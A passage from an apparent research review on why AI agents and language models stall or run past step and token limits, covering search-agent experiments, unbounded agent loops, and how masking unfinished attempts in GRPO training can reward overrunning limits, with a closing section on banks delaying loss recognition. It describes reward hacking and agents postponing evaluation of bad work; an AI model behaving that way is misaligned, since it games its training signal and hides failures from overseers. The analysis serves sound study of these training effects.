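Zhang and colleagues therefore added both facts to the prompt, along with a countdown. The three smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, now answered, but mostly on the last action. Doubling the budget moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made roughly twice as many tool calls to a failing source and got no more questions right.

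Free searches could explain the waiting, because an agent that knows the deadline loses nothing by answering at the last moment. The researchers therefore deducted 0.05 points for each search, a total deduction of 0.35 for seven searches, when a correct answer earned 1 point. The three smaller models still answered at the deadline. The larger Qwen3-32B began to base its decision to stop partly on the evidence, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question regardless of what it had found.

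If the agents had been weighing the running penalty, all of them should have stopped earlier on a dead source. But they only read about the penalty in a prompt and never trained on the resulting scores, so their failure to respond is weak evidence about what a running penalty would do during training.

Underconfidence explains at most some of the searching. The researchers asked three models for their chances of success if they answered now and if they continued, then measured the real chances by replaying the same conversations and forcing an answer. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing. Llama-3.1-8B underestimated the value of answering, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated it. Even when their own estimates favoured answering now, Llama-3.1-8B did so only about 5% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B about 11%.

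Another experiment gave the agents a second search tool, which was slower but worked, and the prompt suggested using it when the first one was no help. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched at the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and its success rate fell to 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. A wish to avoid evaluation can't explain why Llama was slow to switch, because changing tools doesn't bring evaluation any closer.

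Most of these agents seem to lack a step that turns a run of bad results into a decision. To measure this, the researchers compared agents at the same point in a question. An agent that stops based on evidence should answer more often after an unbroken run of useless results than after a history that included something useful. The four open models answered less often, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Adding a running count of useless results to the conversation didn't help the smaller models use it to decide when to stop, either. Ma and colleagues used a count of commands as a remedy for unsubmitted work in their code-reuse experiment, so reminding agents of the time left may help more than reminding them of the evidence.

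A crude fix worked better. After five useless judgments in a row, the surrounding software removed every action except answering. Average success across the six test conditions rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and doubling the budget no longer moved the typical answer. A limit of five suits tools that recover within three results, as these did. If a tool recovers more slowly, the rule can force an answer just before the tool starts working.

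The pattern held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task, but it has exceptions. Without prompting, Claude Sonnet 5 decided when to stop partly from the evidence, though it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the five-result rule applied. By contrast, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing source, often without waiting to see whether the tool would recover.

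Some agents may keep going because their design gives them no way to decline to answer. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter agent on questions that take four steps to answer. Without outside checks, the agent answered 0 out of 10, and every run ended at a step cap or a token limit. A version whose checks could reject an answer and let the agent abstain answered 8 out of 10 and declined the rest. The pilot used only five test items, and the checked version also handled repeated actions and garbled output differently, so the option to abstain may not explain all of the improvement.

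### Loops that never had a limit

Sometimes the software around the model is at fault. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 projects that use language-model agents. They looked for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. Their scanner flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, across 47 projects.

All 68 had no firm limit on how many times the path could repeat. Seventeen were retries, sixteen were repeated tool calls, and fourteen were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, for example, when the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a request for "a real output" and calls the model again. This loop continues for as long as the replies are empty, and no reward is needed to explain it.

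In 26 of the 68 cases, the loop ended only if the model produced the right kind of output. A model that had learned to stall could exploit such a loop, but this would not be visible in the code. Hou and colleagues read the programs without running them, and they excluded agents that make no progress for reasons the code doesn't show. Their scan shows that programming faults are enough to produce endless runs, but not how often agents stall because they benefit from it.

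### How to tell the causes apart

The easiest check is to compare the reward for ending an episode with the reward for waiting, which a designer can do without running an agent. Knox and colleagues advise a similar check whenever a trained agent shows an unwanted pattern of behavior. If waiting doesn't earn more reward, as with the frozen cars, something else is causing the delay. If it does, the agent could still be stalling for another reason, and experiments are needed to find out.

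| Cause of the delay | Larger penalty for a bad result | Longer limit, with a running cost | The agent's estimate and the real odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponement | Waits more | Ends at once when waiting costs more than the penalty | Both poor |
| Underconfidence | Waits more | Ends at once when waiting costs more than the penalty | Estimate poor, real odds good |
| Useful work | Works longer | Works until more effort is no longer worth its cost | Continuing improves the real odds |
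| Faulty stopping rule | No change | Runs on, often to the new limit | Estimate barely affects stopping |

It makes sense to vary the penalty first. In the running example without discounting, with a running cost of 0.05 per step and an unscored cut-off at 100 steps, the total running cost of waiting for the cut-off is 5. An agent with a hopeless result should therefore wait if the final penalty is 10 and end at once if it is 2. An agent caught in a faulty loop should behave the same way in both cases.

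A larger penalty also gives an agent more reason to attempt an honest repair, so an agent doing useful work will keep going for longer. Researchers will mistake that work for stalling unless the task is beyond repair. A task that depends on a search tool that never recovers is nearly beyond repair, although a model may still know the answer from memory.

Varying the limit can separate postponement from deadline-following. If the cut-off moves from 100 steps to 400, the total penalty for waiting until then rises from 5 to 20, and an agent facing a penalty of 10 for a bad outcome should now end immediately. An agent that always answers at the deadline will move to the new deadline, as the smaller models did. The test works only if each step of waiting is penalized. Otherwise both kinds of agent wait until the end, so the doubled budget can't distinguish them by itself.

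Trained agents need retraining for each step limit, because a policy trained only on 100-step episodes has never reached step 300. Some of these agents should also start training from a policy that mostly waits, because random choices almost never lead to an episode being cut off before it is scored.

An underconfident agent, which wrongly expects to fail, has the same reasons to wait as an agent that is right to expect failure, so both respond to penalties and limits in the same way. Telling them apart requires the agent's own estimate of success and a forced answer from the same point, both of which Zhang and colleagues obtained for three of their models. A trained agent's value function can supply the estimate. If the estimate is low but the forced answer is usually right, better calibration should remove the delay. If the estimate is low, the forced answer is usually wrong, and the agent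 waits more as its estimate falls, the incentive to postpone becomes the likelier explanation.

The penalty test still needs to be run on language-model agents. Zhang and colleagues scored wrong and missing answers alike, so their agents could not score better by withholding an answer than by giving a wrong one. To change this, the prompt would need only one more sentence, saying that a wrong answer loses a point and a missing one loses nothing. The agents would also need an explicit way to decline, or sensible abstention would look the same as stalling. This experiment would show only how models respond to a stated penalty. Testing whether training teaches them to stall would require agents that learn from their scores.

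## Does ignoring unfinished attempts teach language models to run past their limits?

Ignoring unfinished attempts can teach language models to run past their limits, at least when the limit is short and wrong answers are common. In one experiment, the share of attempts that hit the limit rose steadily when researchers left those attempts out of training. In another, outputs grew faster when researchers left out more unfinished attempts. But longer outputs sometimes solve more problems, and some models run past their limits for unrelated reasons.

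### Why trainers leave out unfinished attempts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular way to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16, and a program checks each final answer. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. Before the division, each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

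A wrong answer can count against the model even when its reward is 0, because training compares that reward with the rest of the group's.

Each attempt also has a maximum length in tokens. If the model reaches it while still reasoning, there is no final answer to check. Trainers can count the attempt as a failure, which pushes the model towards shorter attempts, or they can mask it, so that its tokens become neither more nor less likely.

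*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes the main case for masking. It argues that a penalty can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was good. When the researchers added masking to plain GRPO, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, went from 30% to 36%. They later added a penalty that grows as an attempt nears the limit. The comparison covers accuracy and the randomness of the model's output, but not how often attempts hit the limit.

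Masking leaves attempts that hit the limit unscored, which can make waiting the better option. Such an attempt has an advantage of 0, which is better than the −0.25 of a wrong answer. A designer who gives wrong answers a reward of 0 may miss this difference, because under GRPO a reward of 0 can still produce a negative advantage.

### A worked example

In a simplified model of one problem, each attempt ends in one of three ways: right with probability 0.2, wrong with probability 0.6, or cut off with probability 0.2. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The policy is a softmax, so each outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Groups are large enough for their averages to match the probabilities. The division by the standard deviation is left out because it changes the size of an update but not its direction.

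Suppose first that the trainer masks cut-offs and averages over finished attempts only. A quarter of those are right, so the advantages are 0.75 for right and −0.25 for wrong. Each outcome's score changes by its probability times its advantage, per unit of learning rate:

right: 0.2 × 0.75 = +0.15

wrong: 0.6 × (−0.25) = −0.15

cut off: 0

An outcome's probability rises if its score changes by more than the probability-weighted average change, which here is 0.2 × 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.15 = −0.06. The score for a cut-off hasn't changed, and a change of zero is 0.06 above that average, so the probability of a cut-off rises by 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012.

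If cut-offs count as failures instead, the group average is 0.2 and the scores change by +0.16 for correct answers, −0.12 for wrong answers and −0.04 for cut-offs. The average change, weighted by probability, is −0.048, so the probability of a cut-off still rises slightly, by 0.2 × 0.008 = 0.0016. This happens because training lowers the score of wrong answers, the most common outcome, by the most, and some of the probability they lose goes to cut-offs.

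A third option is to mask cut-off attempts but still count their zeros in the group average. The remaining attempts' advantages then no longer average to zero, so the calculation first subtracts their average and is otherwise the same.

| Treatment of cut-offs | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Advantage if cut off | Change in cut-off probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.0016 |
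| Mask, keep in the average | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.0099 |
| Mask, leave out of the average | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.012 |

With r, w and c for the probabilities of right, wrong and cut-off, full masking changes the cut-off probability by

c × (w − r) × rw/(r + w)

Only w − r can be negative here, so the probability of a cut-off rises only where wrong answers outnumber right ones. With 60% right and 20% wrong, it would fall by 0.012. Counting cut-offs as failures would make it fall by 0.043, so masking slows the decline even on problems the model mostly gets right. If r is zero, the probability doesn't change, because the finished attempts are all equally bad and the update is zero.

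The cut-off probability doesn't keep rising in this example. Training raises the score for right answers and lowers the score for wrong ones by the same amount, so right answers eventually become as likely as wrong ones. At that point, right and wrong are each at 39% and the cut-off probability peaks at about 22%, then falls. A steady rise requires problems that the model keeps failing, or some way of treating its bad attempts differently from its good ones.

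A real model has such a way, because it writes one token at a time and its text so far may hint at how the attempt will go. Suppose an attempt has a chance s of being right if it finishes. Under full masking, the expected advantage of finishing is

s × 0.75 − (1 − s) × 0.25 = s − 0.25

If unfinished attempts are ignored, running to the limit has an advantage of 0. Finishing has an expected advantage of s − 0.25, where s is the attempt's chance of success and 0.25 is the success rate among finished attempts. Training therefore favours running to the limit whenever s is below 25%. If cut-offs count as failures, the expected advantage is s − 0.2 for finishing and −0.2 for running to the limit, so finishing is better whenever the attempt has any chance of success.

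The threshold also moves. Suppose half the finished attempts had a 10% chance of being right and half had 40%. If the weak half stops finishing, accuracy among finished attempts rises from 25% to 40%, though no attempt has improved. Overall accuracy falls from 20% to 16% because the weak attempts no longer produce any right answers. The threshold is now 40%, so an attempt with a 35% chance of being right also does better by running past the limit.

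If certain kinds of text tend to end in wrong answers, training can make the model less likely to finish an attempt after writing them, even if it doesn't predict its own failure.

### Rising cut-offs in a mathematics model

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu et al., 2025) tests all three treatments in the table on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model was trained on groups of 16 attempts with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

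The researchers start from the fact that overall accuracy is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 in their example). When cut-offs count as failures, a model can raise overall accuracy by improving either factor. In the researchers' 8K run without masking, about 40% of attempts hit the limit at first. For roughly the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because more attempts finished, while the accuracy of finished attempts dropped sharply. The researchers hoped that masking would direct training towards the quality of the answers instead.

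Full masking raised the accuracy of finished attempts, but the share of attempts that hit the limit also rose steadily, and overall accuracy fell. He et al. call this "a form of reward hacking", meaning that the model scored better on the training signal without getting better at the task. When they masked cut-off attempts but kept them in the group average, the results fell between those of full masking and no masking. The worked example also puts this treatment in between, but closer to full masking.

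This is the clearest evidence that masking can teach a model to run past its limit, because the runs differed only in how they treated cut-offs. Finished answers got better while overall accuracy got worse, which is also what the example predicts if weak attempts stop finishing. This doesn't prove that weak attempts stopped finishing, because masking also removes the pressure to be brief. Attempts of every quality could have grown longer, and the finished ones could have improved because the model spent more tokens on them. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of which problems the cut-off attempts came from, or of how those attempts would have ended with a higher token limit.

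The researchers also tested the trained models on the 2024 AIME with a 32K limit, where attempts typically finish. All three treatments reached the same accuracy, so masking hadn't damaged the model's mathematics, but the extra length hadn't improved it either. Without masking, the 8K stage of the researchers' main run cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy. They suggest that masking may have failed to help because it left fewer attempts to learn from, and they dropped it from their final recipe.

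*PAEC* (2026), a paper on a different change to training, includes a run without masking. With a limit of 3,072 tokens and no reward for unfinished answers, about a tenth of attempts hit the limit at first, and fewer did as training went on.

### When masking helps

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They trained another 7-billion-parameter model in four mathematics stages, with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens, and compared masking with a penalty in each. Masking clearly helped at 8K, helped less at 16K, made almost no difference at 24K and hurt at 32K.

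The researchers attribute this to how often sound attempts hit the limit. At the start of the 8K stage, about 30% of attempts ran over, and penalising all of them added a lot of noise to training. With a longer limit, fewer attempts run over. Those that still do may also deserve the penalty more, since *DAPO* reports that excessively long outputs often contain gibberish and repeated words.

That explanation doesn't account for the disagreement at 8K. He et al. began with a larger share of cut-off attempts, about 40%, and still found no benefit from masking. The two groups started from different models, so a model's existing habits may matter as much as the limit. Both groups tested their models with a 32K limit, which makes a habit of running past 8K hard to detect, because a model with that habit would fail at 8K but still do well on the test.

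The final stage gives the most detailed comparison. The scores below are percentages for the model tested at two limits after 32K training. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and v5 and v6 cover different periods.

| Test | Masked, 32K test | Penalised, 32K test | Masked, 64K test | Penalised, 64K test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
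| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The penalised model wrote shorter answers and scored higher on every test. On the AIME, doubling the length limit narrowed its lead from 1.2 points to 0.6 and 0.3, which fits with the masked model sometimes running out of space. But Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of a 2024 AIME score at 0.7 points, so a difference of 1.2 could easily be chance. The gap of about 3 points on the newer programming problems is harder to attribute to chance, and it stayed the same at 64K, so the limit can't explain it.

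All these runs also started from a model trained with masking in the earlier stages. The comparison therefore shows the effect of ending masking at 32K, and is weaker evidence of how a model never trained with masking would behave.

### More masking, faster growth

If masking makes outputs longer, masking more of the cut-off outputs should make length grow faster. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming problems, mainly with a 4-billion-parameter model and an 8K limit. It compared no masking, full masking and a partial version called conditional truncation masking.

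The conditional version masks an attempt only if it has reached the maximum length, hasn't given a wrong answer and isn't repeating itself. An attempt counts as repetitive if its last 128 tokens match the 128 before them. The method masks a random share of the qualifying attempts, such as 30%. All other attempts, including repetitive ones, keep their normal advantage. This protects potentially useful unfinished reasoning but not loops.

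With more masking, outputs grew faster and settled closer to the maximum length. Scores rose quickly, peaked, and then declined to a stable level. With heavier masking, the peak came sooner but was lower. Scores dropped rapidly after the peak under full masking, but not under the conditional version. More masking also reduced the variety of the model's outputs.

Masking 30% of qualifying attempts made outputs grow about as fast as masking all of them, which the worked example doesn't predict. This method keeps masked attempts in the group average, and in the example full masking then raises the cut-off probability by 0.0099, while 30% masking raises it by only 0.0041. Something else probably contributed to the growth. Perhaps models learn to write at length from the non-repetitive attempts, and masking a few of those is enough.

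Li and colleagues see the growth as desirable. In their experiments, training with a very short limit had the lasting effect of making the model's outputs shorter and less varied, and raising the limit later barely helped once training had gone on long enough. If this holds generally, penalising cut-offs early could limit what a model can learn afterwards. In contrast, the mathematics model trained by He and colleagues gave longer and better answers as soon as they raised the limit from 8K to 16K.

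The full method, called MicroCoder-GRPO, also scored better than the methods it was compared with. After training at 4K, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 37.7% of LiveCodeBench problems at that limit and 38.7% at 8K. *DAPO*'s algorithm, without masking in this comparison, reached 35.9% and 36.3%. MicroCoder-GRPO also sets the sampling temperature (how random the outputs are) differently, so masking may not explain all of the improvement.

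### Agents that run out of steps

An agent that uses tools can run out of time or steps as well as tokens. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent, built with the Agentica project, that was trained by reinforcement learning to repair real software on about 4,500 tasks. Its reward is 1 if the repaired program passes the tests and 0 if not. Training masks every episode that fills the context window (the text the model can take in at once), takes more than 20 minutes to generate or reaches the maximum number of steps.

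The developers give two reasons for this, both different from the concern in *DAPO* about punishing good work. First, they want to avoid rewarding accidental success. An agent may fix the bug in its first ten steps without realising it, then edit unrelated files until time runs out. If the program still passes, an ordinary update reinforces the pointless edits too. Second, masking should encourage the agent to test its work until it is confident, because it earns the reward only by submitting. In a comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward, although SWE-Master, another coding-agent project, had a contrary result.

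Their other reason is that masking seems to shift effort from long thoughts to more actions. In a run with masking, the average response became shorter while the number of steps per episode rose.

The agent may take more steps because it tests more carefully or because it puts off submitting bad repairs. The masking rule rewards both, since an agent with a good repair earns nothing until it submits, while an agent with a bad one can avoid a below-average result by running out of steps. Together AI shows the growth in steps only for a run with masking, so the growth might have happened without masking too. A breakdown of how episodes ended would separate the two explanations better than average length does, because careful testing should lead to more submissions and stalling should lead to more episodes that hit a limit.

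*SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder form of masking for agents that search the web. The agents can take up to eight turns, and 10–15% of training runs ended without a valid answer because they ran out of turns or tokens. Each of these runs gets a reward of −0.2, which counts toward the group average, but the run's own tokens don't affect the update.

Keeping the penalty in the average makes every finished run look better by comparison, including the wrong ones. In the worked example, this scheme raises the cut-off probability by 0.0083, compared with 0.0099 when cut-offs count as zeros in the average. A penalty of 1 would reduce the rise to 0.0016, the same as counting cut-offs as failures. So designers can keep the noisy tokens of unfinished attempts out of the update and still give the agent an incentive to finish.

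When Zeng and colleagues trained on unfinished runs as failures instead, scores fell on all four groups of tests:

| Test | Unfinished runs masked | Unfinished runs treated as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several facts | 0.650 | 0.631 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.475 | 0.457 |
| WebWalkerQA (finding information on websites) | 0.474 | 0.432 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 0.510 | 0.497 |

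The researchers found that these search agents tend to answer after too few searches, which is the opposite of stalling. A penalty for running out of turns gives them another reason to stop early. The comparison covers scores but not the share of unfinished runs, so masking may have made the agents run out of turns more often as well as answer better.

### Running over without masking

Models also run past their limits when nobody has masked anything. In *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build AI systems. One task gave each agent 12 hours to train a coding model by reinforcement learning. The model MiniMax M3, working through the Codex software, did this badly. It trained on only 72 episodes, including 26 cancelled runs that it had labelled as failures, and it left the tools' replies out of the training text.

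The resulting model often failed to stop reasoning. In 74 of 100 software repair trials, at least one turn reached the output limit of 8,192 tokens without calling a tool, compared with 24 for the untrained model. It solved 9 of the tasks, compared with 33 for the untrained model. Masking can't be the cause, since the cancelled runs counted as failures. The missing replies or an unusually high learning rate are more likely explanations, though the paper doesn't isolate the effect of either.

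In another of the benchmark's tasks, agents prepared a small model for a fixed round of reinforcement learning in which unfinished answers scored zero. Several agents trained the model to imitate long reasoning without teaching it to finish. After the reinforcement learning, the version prepared by Kimi K3 with Claude Code still hit a 16K limit on 78% of its answers to a mathematics test. Counting cut-offs as failures may not be enough to fix a model like this. If every attempt in a group hits the limit, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the penalty.

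Discarding unfinished work doesn't always produce long episodes, either. GPT-6.1 Sol, another agent in the benchmark, designed a training system that aborted unfinished episodes after a time limit and dropped the whole group they belonged to. The model it trained made 113 tool calls per repair task, slightly fewer than the 119 made by a model trained with an expert-built recipe. The comparison is loose because the two systems differed in many other ways, but a shared time limit may favour short episodes because only groups that finish in time are used for training.

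### Is longer work simply better?

Length could also grow under masking because hard problems need long answers and a penalty had kept the model from writing them. Zeng and colleagues tracked their search agent at four points in training and found that it made more tool calls as it became more accurate. When they cut its budget from eight steps to six, scores fell on every test. Li and colleagues saw outputs grow faster and further on harder programming problems. A model that learns to use its full budget will sometimes overrun it.

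*Cliff* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for this view. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, and the advantages in a group add up to zero. From this, the paper derives that GRPO pushes a model towards longer outputs if and only if the model's correct attempts are longer on average than its incorrect ones. Growth in output length would then mean that longer attempts are correct more often.

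But masking changes which attempts go into that average. Suppose right answers average 5,000 tokens, wrong answers average 4,500, and cut-offs stop at 8,000, with the probabilities from the worked example. If cut-offs count as wrong, the average wrong attempt has 5,375 tokens, and the model learns to write less. If the trainer masks them, the average falls to 4,500 and the model learns to write more, because masking removes the longest attempts, which are the least likely to produce an answer. So when the trainer uses masking, the rule doesn't exclude a harmful kind of growth.

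There is also evidence that extra length is often wasted. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO often drifts towards overlong reasoning, and that discouraging length made answers both shorter and more accurate in many settings. For Together AI's coding agent, raising the limit above 32K tokens added at most 2 percentage points. At 32K, He and colleagues' models were equally accurate with or without masking, but the unmasked model used fewer tokens.

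A third explanation is how some versions of GRPO average their updates. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that if the algorithm first averages over the tokens within each attempt, a token in a long attempt carries less weight than one in a short attempt. Each token in a long wrong answer is then penalized less than one in a short wrong answer, so a model that is mostly wrong drifts towards longer outputs. According to the paper, the effect is small in GRPO itself. He et al. and Liu et al. both average over all tokens at once, which removes this bias, so it probably doesn't explain their results.

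The evidence that masking can increase cut-offs is therefore fairly good for one mathematics model at a short limit, and the programming experiments also suggest that it can. The evidence that the models were postponing evaluation is much weaker, because none of these studies measured whether the model expected to fail. A model avoiding bad results would run on mainly in attempts that were going badly, while one that had merely lost the pressure to be brief would run on in good and bad attempts alike.

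Researchers could tell these apart here too by collecting forced answers and self-estimates, as Zhang and colleagues did with search agents, at a point such as 6,000 tokens into an 8,000-token limit. If masking mostly adds cut-offs among attempts with a low chance of success at that point, the incentive in the worked example is probably contributing.

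## Why do banks put off recording losses, and what does it cost?

Banks put off recording losses mainly because a recorded loss reduces their capital, and regulators step in when capital runs low. Delay is easier to study in banks than in language models because researchers can often compare what a bank reported with loan records that show when a borrower stopped paying. Researchers have found delay in several countries, most often at banks with little capital, but they disagree about how common it is in the United States today.

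### What the owners gain by waiting

Go back to the bank with capital of 8 that lent 10 to a builder whose business has collapsed. Suppose that each year the bank lends the builder the 5% interest, and that the unfinished building loses 0.4 of its resale value. Ignoring tax and dividends, the accounts develop like this:

| Years of waiting | Builder owes | Bank could recover | Capital the bank reports | Capital if it recorded the loss |
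|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 2 | 10.8 | 0 |

Reported capital rises every year while the bank gets poorer. Recording the loss also gets harder, because it grows from 6 to almost 11. The agent's penalty is fixed at 10, so the bank needs a stronger reason to wait than the agent does.

Banks put off recording losses partly because capital is expensive to replace. A bank whose capital falls below the required level has to raise more, which existing owners often resist, or accept a regulator's intervention. Another reason is the owners' limited liability, which matters most when the bank has little capital left.

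Suppose the bank had lent 10 to each of three builders in the same town and could now recover 12 of the 30. If it records the losses, its assets are worth 82 against deposits of 92. The owners have nothing left, and depositors or their insurer lose 10. If the bank waits a year, there is a 10% chance that the property market recovers and all three builders repay with interest, which leaves the owners with 9.5. Otherwise the bank recovers only 9, and depositors or their insurer lose 13.

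Waiting raises the expected value of the owners' stake from 0 to 0.95, but it also raises the expected loss to everyone else from 10 to 11.7. Waiting is therefore a good investment for the owners but a bad one overall, because the added loss to others exceeds the owners' gain.

### Japan in the 1990s

Japanese share prices fell by about 60% in the three years after their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992. Many borrowers could no longer repay their loans, and the land they had pledged as collateral was now worth less than they owed.

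The rules on bad loans let banks set aside much less money if they restructured a loan instead of admitting this. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) explain in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* that a bank usually had to hold reserves of 70% against a loan it classed as "at risk", but at most 15% if it restructured the loan, for example by cutting the interest rate. Classing the builder's loan as at risk would therefore deduct 7 from the bank's capital and leave 1, while restructuring it would deduct at most 1.5 and leave at least 6.5.

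In *Unnatural Selection*, Peek and Rosengren (2003) linked banks to the listed companies that borrowed from them between 1993 and 1999. For each of 96,565 combinations of bank, company and year, they checked whether the bank had increased its lending. Companies with lower profits or fewer liquid assets were more likely to get additional credit.

Share prices suggest that banks were not backing companies they knew were about to recover. When a company's main bank increased its lending to it between 1996 and 1998, the company's shares returned about 3 percentage points less over the following year, after controlling for year and industry.

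Being close to the capital minimum mainly affected banks' lending to the weakest companies. Peek and Rosengren's estimates imply that the odds of a bank increasing its lending to an average company were only about 8% higher if the bank was within one percentage point of its minimum than if it had over two points to spare. For a company with a return on assets of −2%, flat sales and a tenth of its assets liquid, the odds were about 40% higher. Both figures combine several imprecise estimates.

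Banks also had motives besides capital. Peek and Chakraborty's *Lending to Unhealthy Firms* lists two that economists have proposed: old business ties between banks and borrowers, and government pressure to prevent bankruptcies. Peek and Rosengren found signs of both. Main banks favoured weak companies most strongly, and government-controlled banks favoured them too. Insurers and other non-bank lenders with no ties to the borrower showed no clear tendency to favour weak companies.

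*Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005) “Unnatural Selection”* (Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi, 2016) reanalysed the data behind the published version of the study. Banks with little capital did favour unviable companies more, but a wish to protect thin capital can't explain why better-capitalised banks favoured them too.

However, a Japanese bank's reported capital was a poor guide to its health. According to Peek and Rosengren, the governor of the Bank of Japan told parliament that the banks' capital ratio in March 2001 would have been 7% by US standards, not the reported 11%. Some banks that looked well capitalised probably had losses to hide too.

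Caballero and colleagues tried to measure what all this lending cost the economy. They estimated the lowest interest bill a company could plausibly have, using the cheapest rates available to the best borrowers, and called the company a "zombie" if it paid less. By the early 2000s, about 30% of listed companies in the industries they studied were zombies, and they held about 15% of the assets. The test doesn't use profits, so a company doesn't have to perform badly to count as a zombie. But it would miss the builder, who pays a normal interest rate with borrowed money.

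Zombie companies hurt healthy competitors by keeping prices low and holding on to workers. Caballero and colleagues estimate that healthy companies invested 4% to 36% less per year, depending on the industry, than they would have if zombies had stayed as rare as before.

These are extrapolations, and later research is mixed. An Italian study by Schivardi and colleagues found no such harm to healthy firms. Results also depend on how a zombie is defined. In a review, Acharya and coauthors compared several definitions on US listed companies and found harm to competitors only with those based on subsidised interest.

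### How to find a loss that a bank hasn't recorded

Low interest rates are evidence of generous lending, but they don't show when a bank recorded a loss. Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo (2019), in *When losses turn into loans*, developed a more direct test for Portugal, where the provision a bank had to make on a bad loan rose in steps with the number of months the loan was overdue. Banks reported the number of months overdue to the central bank's credit register every month.

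A loan that is one month overdue in March should be two months overdue in April, unless the borrower has paid. If B(t, k) is the amount that a bank reports as k months overdue in month t, the unexplained amount is

E(t, k) = B(t, k) − B(t − 1, k − 1)

Suppose a firm owes 100 that was one month overdue in March, and nothing else has fallen overdue. If the bank still reports the 100 as one month overdue in April, the formula gives 100 − 0 = 100. The full method also accounts for repayments, write-offs and newly missed instalments.

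Banks kept the reported number of months overdue low mainly in two ways. Some averaged newly missed instalments with older ones, although the rules required them to report the longest delay. Others made a new loan that repaid the oldest overdue part. Careless bookkeeping wouldn't explain the pattern of under-reporting, which clustered just before the points where the required provision jumped and was usually greater before a bigger jump. It did not cluster before jumps that applied only to loans with other kinds of collateral.

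The method probably understates the problem. It compares each month only with the one before, so it doesn't capture how far a loan has fallen behind in total. It also misses borrowers like the builder, who are never overdue.

*Corporate stress and bank nonperforming loans* (Choudhary and Jain, 2021) compares banks in Pakistan that lent to the same firm, using data on 2,726 firms. On average, banks reported 17% of these loans as more than 90 days overdue at some point. For the quarter of banks with the least capital relative to their assets, the figure was 3.8 percentage points lower. Yet these banks were 1.3 percentage points more likely to eventually report a default, against an average of 6%.

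That is consistent with losses growing while the bank waits, though Choudhary and Jain call the evidence for this link suggestive. The weak banks didn't increase their share of lending to troubled firms, and they reduced the total amount. So a bank can record a loss late without evergreening the loan.

Researchers who can see only a bank's published accounts can still check whether its provisions lag behind its bad loans. A bank that records losses promptly should add to its provisions before its loans go bad, or as they do. If provisions rise only a few quarters later, the bank was probably slow to record its losses.

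Simple versions of this test can give wrong results because the bank also decides which loans to call bad. If a bank evergreens the builder's loan, it reports no bad loan and no provision, so the test shows no lag. A bank that records losses promptly can look slow if its loans are backed by excellent collateral, because it needs few provisions even when many borrowers stop paying.

### Portugal raises the stakes

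In October 2011, the European Banking Authority told the continent's largest banks to reach a capital ratio of 9% by June 2012. The banks had not expected the full demand, since they had gone through a stress test only a few months earlier. A Portuguese bank's shortfall depended largely on its holdings of eurozone government bonds. Blattner and colleagues could therefore compare banks that had large shortfalls with other banks, using records that covered more than 90% of Portuguese lending.

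Until the announcement, under-reporting had been rising at the same pace in both groups. It then rose sharply at the affected banks and stayed high until the deadline, when those banks reversed the increase.

The affected banks also changed whom they lent to. Among firms whose loan losses banks had already been under-reporting, those that borrowed only from affected banks ended up with 16% more credit than those that borrowed only from other banks. Among all other firms, those that borrowed from affected banks ended up with 14% less. Distressed firms whose overdue loans the banks had reported correctly saw no comparable increase, so the banks were favoring firms whose failure would have brought unrecorded losses into the accounts, rather than weak borrowers in general.

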